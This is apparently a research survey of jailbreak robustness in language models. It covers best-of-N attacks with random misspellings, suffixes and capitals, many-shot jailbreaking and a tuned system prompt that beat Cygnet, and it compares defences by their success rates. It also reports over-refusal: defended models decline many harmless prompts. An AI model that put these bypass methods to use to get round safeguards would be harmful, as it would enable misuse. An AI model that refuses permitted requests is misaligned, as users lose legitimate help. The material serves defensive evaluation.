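Vega and colleagues published per-attempt rates for one side experiment, in which they added random suffixes of fixed length to prompts for Zephyr and R2D2. With five-character suffixes, the average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time against Zephyr and 33.0% against R2D2, a reduction of 60%. Over 25 attempts, at least one succeeded for 93.8% of requests against Zephyr and 70.5% against R2D2, a reduction of only 25%. Both calculations used the same models, prompts and judge. The plain prompt succeeded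 62.0% of the time against R2D2, so a single prompt with a suffix was much less likely to succeed, and the suffixes were the stronger attack only because the attacker could try 25 of them.

Repetition also has a large effect on models without an added defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tried each of 100 HarmBench requests 100 times, with scrambled words, random capitals and character noise. The models sampled tokens at temperature 1, so randomness in decoding also contributed to the result.

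| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of requests with a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% |

A fairer before-and-after comparison would give the plain prompt as many attempts as the altered one, with responses sampled randomly so that they differ. Vega and colleagues repeated plain prompts in this way on the original models but not on the defended ones. The closest result for a defended model is from Hu and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking and found that random alterations succeeded far more often than repeated plain requests. Unless the two attacks differed greatly in their number of attempts, the alterations themselves must have helped.

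### Later tests of other defences

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran a similar before-and-after test with far more attempts. They compared the original Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B with five defended versions of each. Two of the defences were CAT and LAT. The others were:

- Augmented refusal training, which trains the model on answers that open harmfully and then turn into a refusal.
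- DeepRefusal, a variant of the refusal-feature method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and positions.
- Fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong's own method, which works in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction on which the model currently relies to refuse, removes it together with all those from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them.

Fail-closed alignment is based on the idea that many attacks work by suppressing a single direction, so a model with several independent ways of refusing should be harder to defeat. In Coalson and Hong's tests, removing one direction from the original Llama 3 8B made it comply with 92% of harmful requests.

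The plain test made one attempt at each of 200 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. The best-of-N attack used up to 7,200 random variants of each request, with changes such as shuffled characters and random capitals.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B, plain | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 variants | Gemma 2 2B, plain | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 98% | 2.0% | 82% |
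| Augmented refusal training | 0.0% | 58% | 0.5% | 12% |
| CAT | 0.0% | 22% | 0.5% | 48% |
| LAT | 0.0% | 20% | 0.0% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 24% | 0.0% | 8% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0% | 14% | 0.0% | 12% |

On the plain test, the original models refused at least 98% of the requests and the defended models refused nearly all of them, so the test barely distinguishes them. With 7,200 variants, the defended models' attack success rates ranged from 8% to 58%. All five defences lowered the success rate substantially, but none brought it close to the near-zero rates on the plain test.

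How well a defence did also depended on the model. Augmented refusal training was the weakest of the five on Llama 2 but among the better ones on Gemma 2, while CAT ranked in the middle on Llama 2 and last on Gemma 2. Smaller differences may be noise. Every rate at 7,200 variants is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a test set of 50 requests, so a four-point gap between two defences could come from two requests.

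The number of attempts also affects how the defences compare. On Gemma 2, DeepRefusal's rate rose from 1.3% with 1,200 variants to 8.0% with 7,200, while augmented refusal training's rose from 7.8% to 12.0%. A developer who stopped at 1,200 would have greatly overestimated DeepRefusal's lead.

Some of these defended models resist attacks partly because they also refuse many harmless prompts. DeepRefusal had the lowest best-of-N rate on Gemma 2, but the defended model answered only 34% of the harmless, suspicious-sounding prompts from XSTest, while the original answered 98%. LAT had the second-lowest rate on Llama 2, but it reduced the share of these prompts that the model answered from 72% to 10%. With fail-closed alignment, Gemma 2 answered 88% and Llama 2 answered 46%, although the training included other prompts from XSTest.

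The difference in the number of attempts is even greater here, one against 7,200. Coalson and Hong also tested the effect of changing the text while keeping the number of attempts the same. They removed every vowel from the 200 requests and sent each request once to each of five models. This change is fixed rather than random, and it damages the text more than a few typing errors would. Llama 3 8B complied with 9.0% of these requests, up from 2.5% in plain form, but the rates for the other four models changed by two points or less. The average success rate was 3.5% without vowels and 1.9% with them. After fail-closed alignment, the average without vowels was 0.1%. Even before the defence, a single damaged prompt rarely worked against most of these models, which suggests that the very high best-of-N rates depend heavily on the number of varied attempts.

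The absolute rates in the two sets of experiments are not comparable. Llama 3 8B complied with 23.6% of plain requests in Vega and colleagues' tests and with 2.5% in Coalson and Hong's. The judges differed, and SORRY-Bench contains many milder requests that a model may reasonably answer.

### Per-attempt rates before and after training

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a rough per-attempt comparison of a model before and after all the training that follows pretraining. Biroli tested the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct version. He mainly added random noise to the embeddings, but a separate check with character-level noise supported the same statistical model.

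The published measure is each request's "effective barrier", the negative natural logarithm of its average success rate per attempt. The mean barrier was 0.72 for the base model and 4.40 for the instruct model. These means correspond to a success rate for a typical request of 49% per attempt before the later training (e^−0.72) and 1.2% after it (e^−4.40), about a fortieth as high.

Requests also varied much more in difficulty after training, with the standard deviation of the barrier rising from 0.32 in the base model to 1.76 in the instruct model. A request one standard deviation easier than typical therefore had a per-attempt rate of about 7% in the instruct model. Over 25 independent attempts, that gives an 84% chance of at least one success, compared with about a quarter for the typical request. Training can thus sharply reduce the typical per-attempt rate and still leave a sizeable minority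 of requests vulnerable to a short series of attempts.

Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each model, aiming for success rates of a few percent, so the difference in barriers between the base and chat models may partly reflect different amounts of noise. It also reflects everything that separates a base model from a chat model, including ordinary instruction training, so it is not an estimate of what an added defence contributes.

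### How far these results extend

The models in Vega and colleagues' three pairs all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the original models date from 2023 and 2024. The results show that a defended model can refuse most plain requests and still comply with two or three times as many requests when an attacker has 25 variants of each. The experiment does not establish how common this is among defended models, or how large the difference would be for a recent commercial model.

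Later experiments extend the finding to more defences but barely to newer models. Coalson and Hong applied two of the defences to a more recent model, Granite 4.1 8B. DeepRefusal reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 46.0% to 0.7%, and fail-closed alignment reduced it to 1.9%. The six attacks did not include best-of-N, so the result does not show how the model would respond to many random variants.

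Model size is also an unreliable basis for extrapolation. When Vega and colleagues tested models without an added defence, larger models tended to be safer, but there were clear exceptions. Under character-level changes, Phi 3 Medium complied with 53.3% of requests, while the much smaller Phi 3 Mini complied with 46.4%. In the Qwen 2 family, the rate was 77.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 54.8% for the 1.5-billion model, and 65.8% for the 7-billion model.

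## How far protection spreads beyond the noise used in training

R2D2's adversarial training prompts all ended in optimised suffixes of 20 tokens (about 25 characters). An attacker can use other lengths, so Vega and colleagues tested R2D2 and Zephyr on harmful prompts with random suffixes of 5, 25 and 50 characters, making 25 attempts per prompt at each length.

| Random suffix | Zephyr, 25 attempts | R2D2, 25 attempts | Share of successes removed |
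|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 93.8% | 70.5% | 25% |
| 25 characters | 94.2% | 25.5% | 73% |
| 50 characters | 94.9% | 19.8% | 79% |

Zephyr's rate hardly changed with length, so a longer random suffix is not in itself a weaker attack. R2D2 was trained on 25-character suffixes and resisted 50-character ones slightly better, but it lost most of its protection against 5-character ones. Testing only three lengths doesn't show where between 5 and 25 characters the protection fades.

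Their main before-and-after test was mostly at the weak end of this range. The inserted strings were 5% as long as the prompt, so a 100-character request got five characters, and a request would have needed 500 characters to get a 25-character string. String insertion had a 75.9% success rate against R2D2 in that test. If the test had used fixed 25-character suffixes, R2D2 would have looked about as resistant as Mistral with circuit breaking, against which the success rate was 23.7%.

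Long random suffixes are also a poor choice for the attacker. A single attempt with the plain prompt succeeded against R2D2 on 62.0% of requests, more than twice as many as 25 attempts with a 25-character random suffix. An attacker using random strings would shorten them or leave them out. Resistance to long suffixes is more useful against GCG, which needs an optimised suffix to get past a refusal.

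### Refusing the suffix instead of the request

R2D2 refused more often as the random text grew longer, although the request itself stayed the same. Five random characters cut the average success rate per attempt from 62.0% to 33.0%. The rate was at most 25.5% with 25 characters and at most 19.8% with 50. These limits are the shares of requests with at least one success, which the average over all attempts cannot exceed.

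With a 25-character suffix, average compliance with benign prompts also fell, from 84.9% to 44.7%, so Vega and colleagues suspected that R2D2 was partly reacting to the suffix itself.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. A model picks up a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data and relies on it elsewhere. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to detect grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. In R2D2's training, only harmful requests ended in gibberish, so two quite different rules would both have produced a low loss:

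| Prompt | Covered by R2D2's training | If the rule is "refuse harmful requests" | If the rule is "refuse gibberish at the end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with suffix | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, without suffix | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Harmful, without suffix | No | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless, with suffix | No | Answer | Refuse |

Only the last two rows can distinguish between the rules, and R2D2's behaviour there was mixed. It answered most plain harmful requests, which the second rule would allow. With 25-character suffixes, it complied in only 44.7% of attempts at harmless prompts. It complied even less often with harmful prompts, in no more than 25.5% of attempts, so it did not ignore the content of the request.

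A shortcut, such as refusing any prompt that contains obvious gibberish, would explain why the protection extends to longer random strings but not shorter ones. Fifty random characters are at least as obviously gibberish as 25, while five could pass for a product code or a typo. Zephyr complied just as readily at 50 characters as at five, which suggests that long random strings don't simply make the request harder to understand.

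A developer could keep the model from treating random suffixes as a sign of harm by also adding them to harmless training prompts and training the model to answer those normally. Its refusals would then have to depend on the request itself. Its measured resistance to long suffixes might fall, and the size of the fall would indicate how much of that resistance came from reacting to the suffix.

### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

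Developers have a practical reason to train on short suffixes, because optimising long ones takes more memory and time. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how short the training suffixes can be. They trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with optimised suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens appended to 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, even against 120-token suffixes. For Llama 3 8B, this training took 13.1 hours, compared with 20.2 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

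They also derived a mathematical relation between the two lengths, using a much simpler model than a chatbot: a single attention layer, without the usual nonlinear steps, that performs linear regression. The model reads N worked examples, each an input with its correct value, and predicts the value for a new input. The attacker appends M more examples and shifts each of their inputs by a limited distance, choosing the shifts that make the prediction as wrong as possible. Adversarial training fits the model against this attack with M fixed at M_train.

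Training makes the model put less weight on its context, and the reduction is larger when M_train is larger. This limits the damage from any appended examples, however many there are. Leaving out constants, the damage that an attack can do grows with (M_test/N)², while the trained model's resistance divides it by the square of (M_train/N)². The part of the error bound that depends on the two lengths is therefore

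(M_test²/N²) ÷ (M_train⁴/N⁴) = N² × M_test²/M_train⁴ = N² × (√M_test/M_train)⁴

For a prompt of fixed length N, this term stays the same as long as the ratio √M_test/M_train does. Training at length 10 and testing at 25 gives a ratio of 5/10, and training at 20 and testing at 100 gives 10/20, which is equal. The term therefore stays the same if the training length doubles and the attack length quadruples. Because the formula omits constants, a developer cannot use it to work out which training length is enough.

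The theory does not predict R2D2's one-way pattern. It is consistent with training on one length helping against longer suffixes, but it does not explain why protection would fade at shorter ones. With M_train fixed, the length-dependent term grows with the square of M_test, so the bound is lowest for the shortest suffixes. The three random suffixes were roughly 4, 20 and 40 tokens long, so the term grows about a hundredfold from the shortest to the longest. Over the same range, the attack success rate against R2D2 fell from 70.5% to 19.8%.

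R2D2's results do not refute the theory either, because the two situations differ. An attacker who optimises the suffix gets more room to search with every extra token, but extra random characters gave almost no advantage against Zephyr. The regression task also has no equivalent of refusing. The model has to predict the right value whether or not someone has tampered with the examples, so it can't do well just by reacting to the tampering.

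R2D2's starting point may also have contributed. Fu and colleagues began with models that their developers had already trained for chat, while R2D2 came from a base model and still complied with most plain harmful requests. Shortening the suffix makes a prompt more like a plain request, against which R2D2 had little protection.

Experiments on the five chat models partly support the theory. When Fu and colleagues used GCG, the attack used in training, the success rate rose with √M_test/M_train for every model, with correlations above 0.7. Each correlation covered 48 combinations of training and test lengths, so it does not isolate the effect of shortening the test suffix for one trained model. For other suffix attacks, the relation was often weak or absent. In some of those cases, training had already pushed the success rate close to zero. In others, Fu and colleagues suspect that training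 against a single attack did not protect well against others.

The results for two attacks that use no suffix are also evidence against a pure shortcut. PAIR rewords the request, and DeepInception places it in a role-play scenario.

| Length of training suffix | PAIR, Vicuna 7B | PAIR, Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | DeepInception, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
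| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Some of what these models learned must apply to requests in ordinary text, because a model that had only learned to refuse gibberish would not have become more resistant to either attack. But training on longer suffixes did not further improve protection against PAIR, so protection against longer suffixes is a poor indicator of protection against other kinds of changes to a prompt.

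The experiments could still have missed a partial shortcut, in which the models refuse partly because a prompt has a suffix. As with R2D2, the harmful training prompts had suffixes and the ordinary ones did not. Fu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, to check that the models remained useful, but these instructions had no suffixes either. A model could pass this check and still refuse harmless prompts that end in random characters, the failure Vega and colleagues found in R2D2.

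### Noise in the internal states

Another approach would be to train with random noise inside the model. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) add normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every value in a model's internal states, at every layer, while the model answers. This noise can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They did not train any model with the noise, but they suggest that adding it during safety training could make refusals more robust.

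A developer who trained a model with noise added to its internal state would have a reason to vary the noise strength, σ. Adding independent noise of strength σ to each number in a state of 2,048 numbers produces a disturbance with a total length of about σ × √2048, or 45σ. This length typically varies by less than 1σ between draws. At twice the strength, the length is about 90σ. Training at one strength would therefore include practically no disturbances as large as those at twice that strength, no matter how many samples the developer drew.

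Typing errors can similarly vary in amount. If every training prompt has exactly 5% of its characters altered, the model never sees one with 15% altered during training, but an attacker can choose the percentage. The comparison with internal noise is loose, though, because a typing error changes a few tokens at the input, while Shahani and Scheutz disturb every position at every layer. Training against one might not protect against the other.

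More fine-tuning alone may not make a model resistant to noise. Shahani and Scheutz trained versions of Gemma 2B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems, varying the number of passes through the data and the number of distinct problems. More training helped at first, but under strong noise all versions fell to similar scores. Shahani and Scheutz expect safety training to behave the same way, although they tested only mathematics in this experiment.

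### Training for the same answer

Consistency training aims to make a model give the same answer before and after an irrelevant change to a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to four open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google. They studied changes that add text to the prompt, such as a role-play scenario around a harmful request or a user's mistaken opinion before a factual question. They compared two methods of consistency training.

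The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's answers:

1. Have the current model answer the plain prompt.
2. Pair this answer with the altered prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model for one pass through these pairs, so that it gives the same answer to the altered prompt.

The second, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the internal states while the model reads the prompt:

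loss = average of ‖*h*(altered prompt) − *h*₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here *h* is a state of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the corresponding state of the original model, which stays fixed. The average runs over all layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share.

Before training anything with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its states with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model resisted the suggestion in 49% of cases with no replacement, 86% when they replaced the states at every layer, and 65% when they replaced them at only one. Extra text apparently influences the answer through many layers, so a defence that corrects only one will leave much of that influence in place.

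BCT and ACT both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. BCT had the larger effect, but ACT barely changed how often models refused benign requests. Irpan and colleagues did not train on random typing errors, so we can only infer how well either method would work against them.

BCT should be easy to adapt because it needs only altered copies of a prompt, in any number, and an answer to the plain version. ACT is harder to adapt because it compares only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. Nearly the whole request still matches if a random string comes before it, but if the string comes after, almost nothing matches except the marker that ends the prompt. Scattered errors also shorten the match. In "Write a shorq letter thanking my ne!ghbour for waterin4 the plants", it covers little more than the last two words. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching states at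 every position, but the model's behaviour diverged. ACT still reduced the success of jailbreaks that add text at the end, so even a short match can help.

Consistency training could also avoid R2D2's shortcut. It trains the model to answer an altered harmless prompt as it would answer the original, so a random suffix no longer predicts a refusal. This only works if the training data include altered harmless prompts as well as altered harmful ones.

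Another advantage of BCT is that its target answers come from the current model. Developers often reuse answers from an older model, which can teach a newer model outdated policies or lower its general ability. For every model tested in the experiments on mistaken user opinions, BCT did better overall than fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The methods ranked differently on small and large models. Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered one. When prompts included a user's mistaken opinion, this method was extremely effective on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tests of defended models under random augmentation have mostly used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so their rankings may not hold for larger models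 either.

Even a perfectly consistent model would be only as safe on altered prompts as on plain ones. If a model complies with a plain request, consistency training teaches it to comply with the misspelled versions too. Under greedy decoding, a perfectly consistent model that refuses the plain prompt would refuse every variant. With random decoding, any rare failures on the plain prompt would also occur on the variants. If the model complied with the plain prompt once in 1,000 attempts, it would comply with altered versions at the same rate, and 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one compliant answer.

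### Random augmentations as training data

The simplest defence would be to train the model to refuse many randomly misspelled versions of each harmful training request. No published study appears to have done this and then attacked the model with thousands of new variants. The closest result is for DAT, which trains on generated phrasings with disturbed embeddings. In Hu and colleagues' test, DAT resisted random augmentations on all 100 requests even though its training included no typing errors, so training on them may not be necessary for good protection.

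If a developer did train on random augmentations, the results for R2D2 would be a reason to vary their kind and amount, and to test both smaller and larger amounts than those used in training. The developer should also alter harmless prompts, in training to remove the shortcut and in testing to check whether the model still answers them.

Rare failures would be harder to remove, because fine-tuning usually minimises an average loss. Suppose a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 variants of a request with near certainty, but refuses the remaining one only 10% of the time. The loss on that variant is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, which adds just 0.0023 to the average. If training includes 20 random variants of the request, the chance that any of them is vulnerable is about 2%. An attacker who sends 1,000 random variants has about a 59% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Adversarial training has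 an advantage here because it searches for inputs on which the model fails, which random sampling during training will usually miss.

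## Tests on released models with up to 10,000 attempts

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will almost never appear in a test that sends each request once, or even 25 times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reported the first test large enough to find such failures in commercial models.

The tests used 159 requests from HarmBench, excluding those about copyright and those that come with an accompanying text. Each attempt combined three kinds of random change: scrambled letters within words, random capitals and altered characters. The altered prompts were still readable but much more garbled than a prompt with 5% of its characters changed. The models sampled their answers at temperature 1, so both the prompt and the decoding varied between attempts. The attack on each request stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o judged the answers,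 and people then reviewed every answer it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. Most of the successful answers were comprehensive.

### One plain attempt and 10,000 altered ones

A single attempt in plain wording succeeded on one of the 159 requests (0.6%) against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none against Gemini 1.5 Pro. With up to 10,000 altered attempts per request, the success rates were 78% for Claude and 50% for Gemini.

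Even if no requests succeed when each is tried once, many could succeed over repeated attempts. Suppose each of the 159 requests had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt. Trying each request once would produce no successes 98% of the time, but with 10,000 attempts at each, about 63% of the requests would succeed at least once.

The other commercial models failed on most requests too. The table gives the attack success rates and the estimated cost of a full run, including the judge, at the prices of the time.

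| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Cost of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | $3,428 |

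More than half of the successes against the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, so even an attacker with little money could often succeed. Against GPT-4o, about $9 was enough to succeed on half of the requests. For the Gemini models, fewer than a third of the successes came in the first 100 attempts. A developer who tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with only 100 attempts would have measured a success rate of 11%, less than a quarter of the rate at 10,000. The rate rose by 20 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts and was still rising at the end. Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to this growth.

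Hughes and colleagues tested the Gemini models with Google's optional safety filter turned off, because an attacker could also turn it off.

Both alteration and repetition contributed to the difference between one plain attempt and 10,000 altered ones, since plain requests sent 500 times succeeded on some models, but much less often than altered ones.

Random variation also makes other attacks stronger. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the start of a prompt with example conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On its own, it succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random variation alone succeeded on 74.2% within 6,000 attempts, and the two together on 89.2%. The combined attack reached 74.2% in fewer than 300 attempts. The rates in the table therefore understate what a somewhat more skilled attacker could have achieved with the same number of attempts.

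### Circuit breaking and Cygnet

Hughes and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking and succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an undefended Llama model. In a later test by Hu and colleagues, random augmentations also succeeded on more than half of requests against the same defended model.

It is less clear which undefended model they used. They list Llama 3 8B among the models tested, but call it Llama 3.1 8B when they give the 94% result. The defended model's public page, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, confirms that it is based on Llama 3. Llama 3.1 is a later release, so if the 94% result is for that version, some of the difference between the defended and undefended models' results could come from changes Meta made between the two versions.

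The undefended model was probably Llama 3. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Hughes and Price, reanalysed the same attack data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and identified the model as the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Hughes and colleagues also use both "Llama 3" and "Llama 3.1" for the model behind Cygnet, a commercial system they attacked, which suggests that "3.1" was a slip.

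If so, this compares the same model before and after circuit breaking, with 400 times as many attempts as in Vega and colleagues' experiment. Circuit breaking lowered the attack's success rate by 42 percentage points, a relative reduction of 45%, but the attack still worked on about 83 of the 159 requests.

The 94% is also slightly uncertain, because Schaeffer and colleagues report that every request succeeded against Llama 3 within the attempt limit. Human review may explain the difference. An attack stopped as soon as the judge flagged an answer, so if a reviewer later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues give this as the reason Llama 3's success rate levelled off. The 52% for the defended model was calculated after the same review, so 94% is the right figure to compare it with.

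Even if the undefended model was Llama 3.1, the practical conclusion would hardly change. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 89% of requests within 100 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so both versions resist many random variants poorly.

Cygnet, from the AI security company Gray Swan, adds undisclosed defences to circuit breaking. With 6,000 attempts per request, random variation succeeded on only 5% of requests, far below the 52% for circuit breaking alone. Hughes and colleagues then wrote a system prompt that changed the style of Cygnet's answers, in the hope of getting past classifiers or other safeguards. With this prompt, the success rate rose to 67%. (One figure caption gives 86%, but the text gives 67% throughout.)

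The 5% result for Cygnet is for random variation alone, while the 67% result also depends on a system prompt that people designed and tuned for this target. The 67% is therefore not evidence that random spelling changes alone could defeat Cygnet. It is relevant to people who reach a model through a developer's interface, because they can often write the system prompt. Users of a finished chat product usually cannot.

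Many of the 67% were also partial answers. Circuit breaking can interrupt an answer at any step, and in 90% of the responses that the judge marked as harmful, Cygnet broke off with a message that it had been short-circuited. By then it had already given some harmful information, which was enough to count as a successful attack. A stricter definition of success would have given a lower rate.

Cygnet also began to refuse more often while the experiments were running, even when the requests were harmless. Hughes and colleagues do not explain the change, but it makes the exact rates hard to reproduce.

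### Which requests succeed first

The number of attempts before the first success roughly measures how difficult a request is. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by this number for each model, with those that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. This is close to the highest value one could expect, because chance affects when the first success comes. Even repeated attacks on GPT-4o mini, with different random seeds, produced rankings that correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86. Models from different companies therefore have largely the same weak and strong points, perhaps because their developers train them to refuse similar kinds of requests.

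The rankings of requests are more similar across models than the numbers of attempts. A request that was among the easiest against two models might take a few attempts against one and hundreds against the other. A developer could use a cheap model to find the requests most likely to succeed against a more expensive one, but not to predict how many attempts they would take.

The exception was the Llama model defended with circuit breaking, whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those for other models. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this defence provides a qualitatively different kind of protection. Circuit breaking must have made some requests much harder while barely affecting others, because making every request, say, 50 times harder would have left the order about the same.

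This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that protection was strongest for the kinds of harm covered in training. Requests close to the training data may have become very hard while more distant ones remained easy, but Hughes and colleagues did not test this explanation. The defended model's ranking also contains less information, because nearly half of the requests never succeeded against it and are tied for last place. However, about half of the requests also never succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Hughes and colleagues do not single out that model as an exception.

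A low correlation is useful in practice because an attack that must get past two defences should be less likely to succeed when the defences have different weak points than when they share the same ones.

### System cards and outside tests in 2025 and 2026

The models that Hughes and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and later large tests of random variation used models no newer than that. In 2026, Biroli ran 10,000 variants of each request, but he used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to the embeddings instead of the text. Coalson and Hong tested 7,200 variants on Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Biroli also disputes that the growth in success follows a clean power law.

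The main public evidence on current commercial models is in system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers several kinds of repeated testing. Some tests are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Some tests include classifiers, separate safeguards that block dangerous requests even if the model would have answered them.

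| Test of Fable 5.1 | Number of attempts | What varies between attempts | Classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | One overall rate | The request | No | 94.67% harmless responses |
| Malicious coding requests | 10 per request | Nothing in the prompt | No | 90.3% refused |
| Automated attack on cyber safeguards | Up to 400 calls | The attacker's approach, using feedback | Yes | About as robust as Fable 5 |
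| Trajectory Labs' cyber tests | Over 6,500 in total | The testers' approach | Yes | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs' cyber tests | Over 6,700 in total | Manual and automated prompts | Yes | No output that could be weaponized |
| Prompt injection | 1, 10 and 15 | Different attacks from public competitions | Yes | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% success |

None of these tests sends thousands of random variants of the same request. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts for every request. The two large totals are similar in size, but each covers all of an organization's tests.

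The tests with many attempts also include classifiers, so they measure the whole system and can't isolate how much of the protection comes from fine-tuning. The first two tests measure the model without these extra safeguards, but their published results are averages, from which readers can infer little about repeated attempts.

In the first test, 5.33% of responses were not harmless. With 25 attempts at each request, the share of requests that got at least one such response would be 5.33% if the same requests failed every time, and 75% if every request had an independent 5.33% chance of failing on each attempt. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 0.47% of responses were not harmless, which gives a range of 0.5% to 11%. These failures are not directly comparable with the successes in Hughes and colleagues' tests, because Anthropic graded strictly. For example, many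 of the flagged answers about illegal drugs discouraged their use but included procedural details.

The range of possible results is even wider for the coding test. It used 61 malicious requests with 10 runs of each, so a refusal rate of 90.3% means the model did not refuse in about 59 of 610 runs. Those 59 runs could all come from six requests, or each could come from a different request. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse at least once in 10 runs could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic could calculate the true figure from the runs it already has.

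Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that had learned from a wide range of human attacks. The attacker obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. This is good evidence that the complete system, including its classifiers, resists a strong, varied attack. It doesn't show how much of that resistance comes from safety fine-tuning, and it doesn't rule out rare failures that only a very long series of similar prompts would reveal.

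Only the prompt injection results show how success grows with the number of attempts. They come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and model developers. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models. Going from one attempt to 15 raised the success rate from 0.1% to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, from 0.6% to 6.5% for Fable 5, and from 0.4% to 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

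Even a very low rate on the first attempt thus grew about tenfold over 15 attempts. However, resisting prompt injection differs from refusing a harmful request, because the agent has to recognize that an instruction does not come from its user, and the instruction may not look harmful. Fable 5.1 also passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier intervened, so these rates do not describe Fable 5.1 alone.

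Anthropic has published results for larger numbers of attempts on earlier models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. In tests where the model operated a computer, the rate was still 0% after 200 attempts. The attacking system used reinforcement learning to improve, so its later attempts built on earlier ones, unlike random variants.

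OpenAI and Google have published less about repeated attempts, at least for the models VentureBeat compared. VentureBeat found no published success rate at 100 attempts for GPT-5, o3 or o1. In a separate comparison, it noted that OpenAI gave prompt injection scores for GPT-5.2 but did not show how they changed over repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates of this kind.

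More recent OpenAI models refuse more attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. It also found Astra more resistant in longer interactions. This is direct evidence that training has improved, because the gain comes from the model's own refusals and not only from the safeguards around it. But as with Anthropic's figure, the average refusal rate leaves it unclear whether the remaining 8.5% comes from a few requests that always succeed or from many that succeed occasionally.

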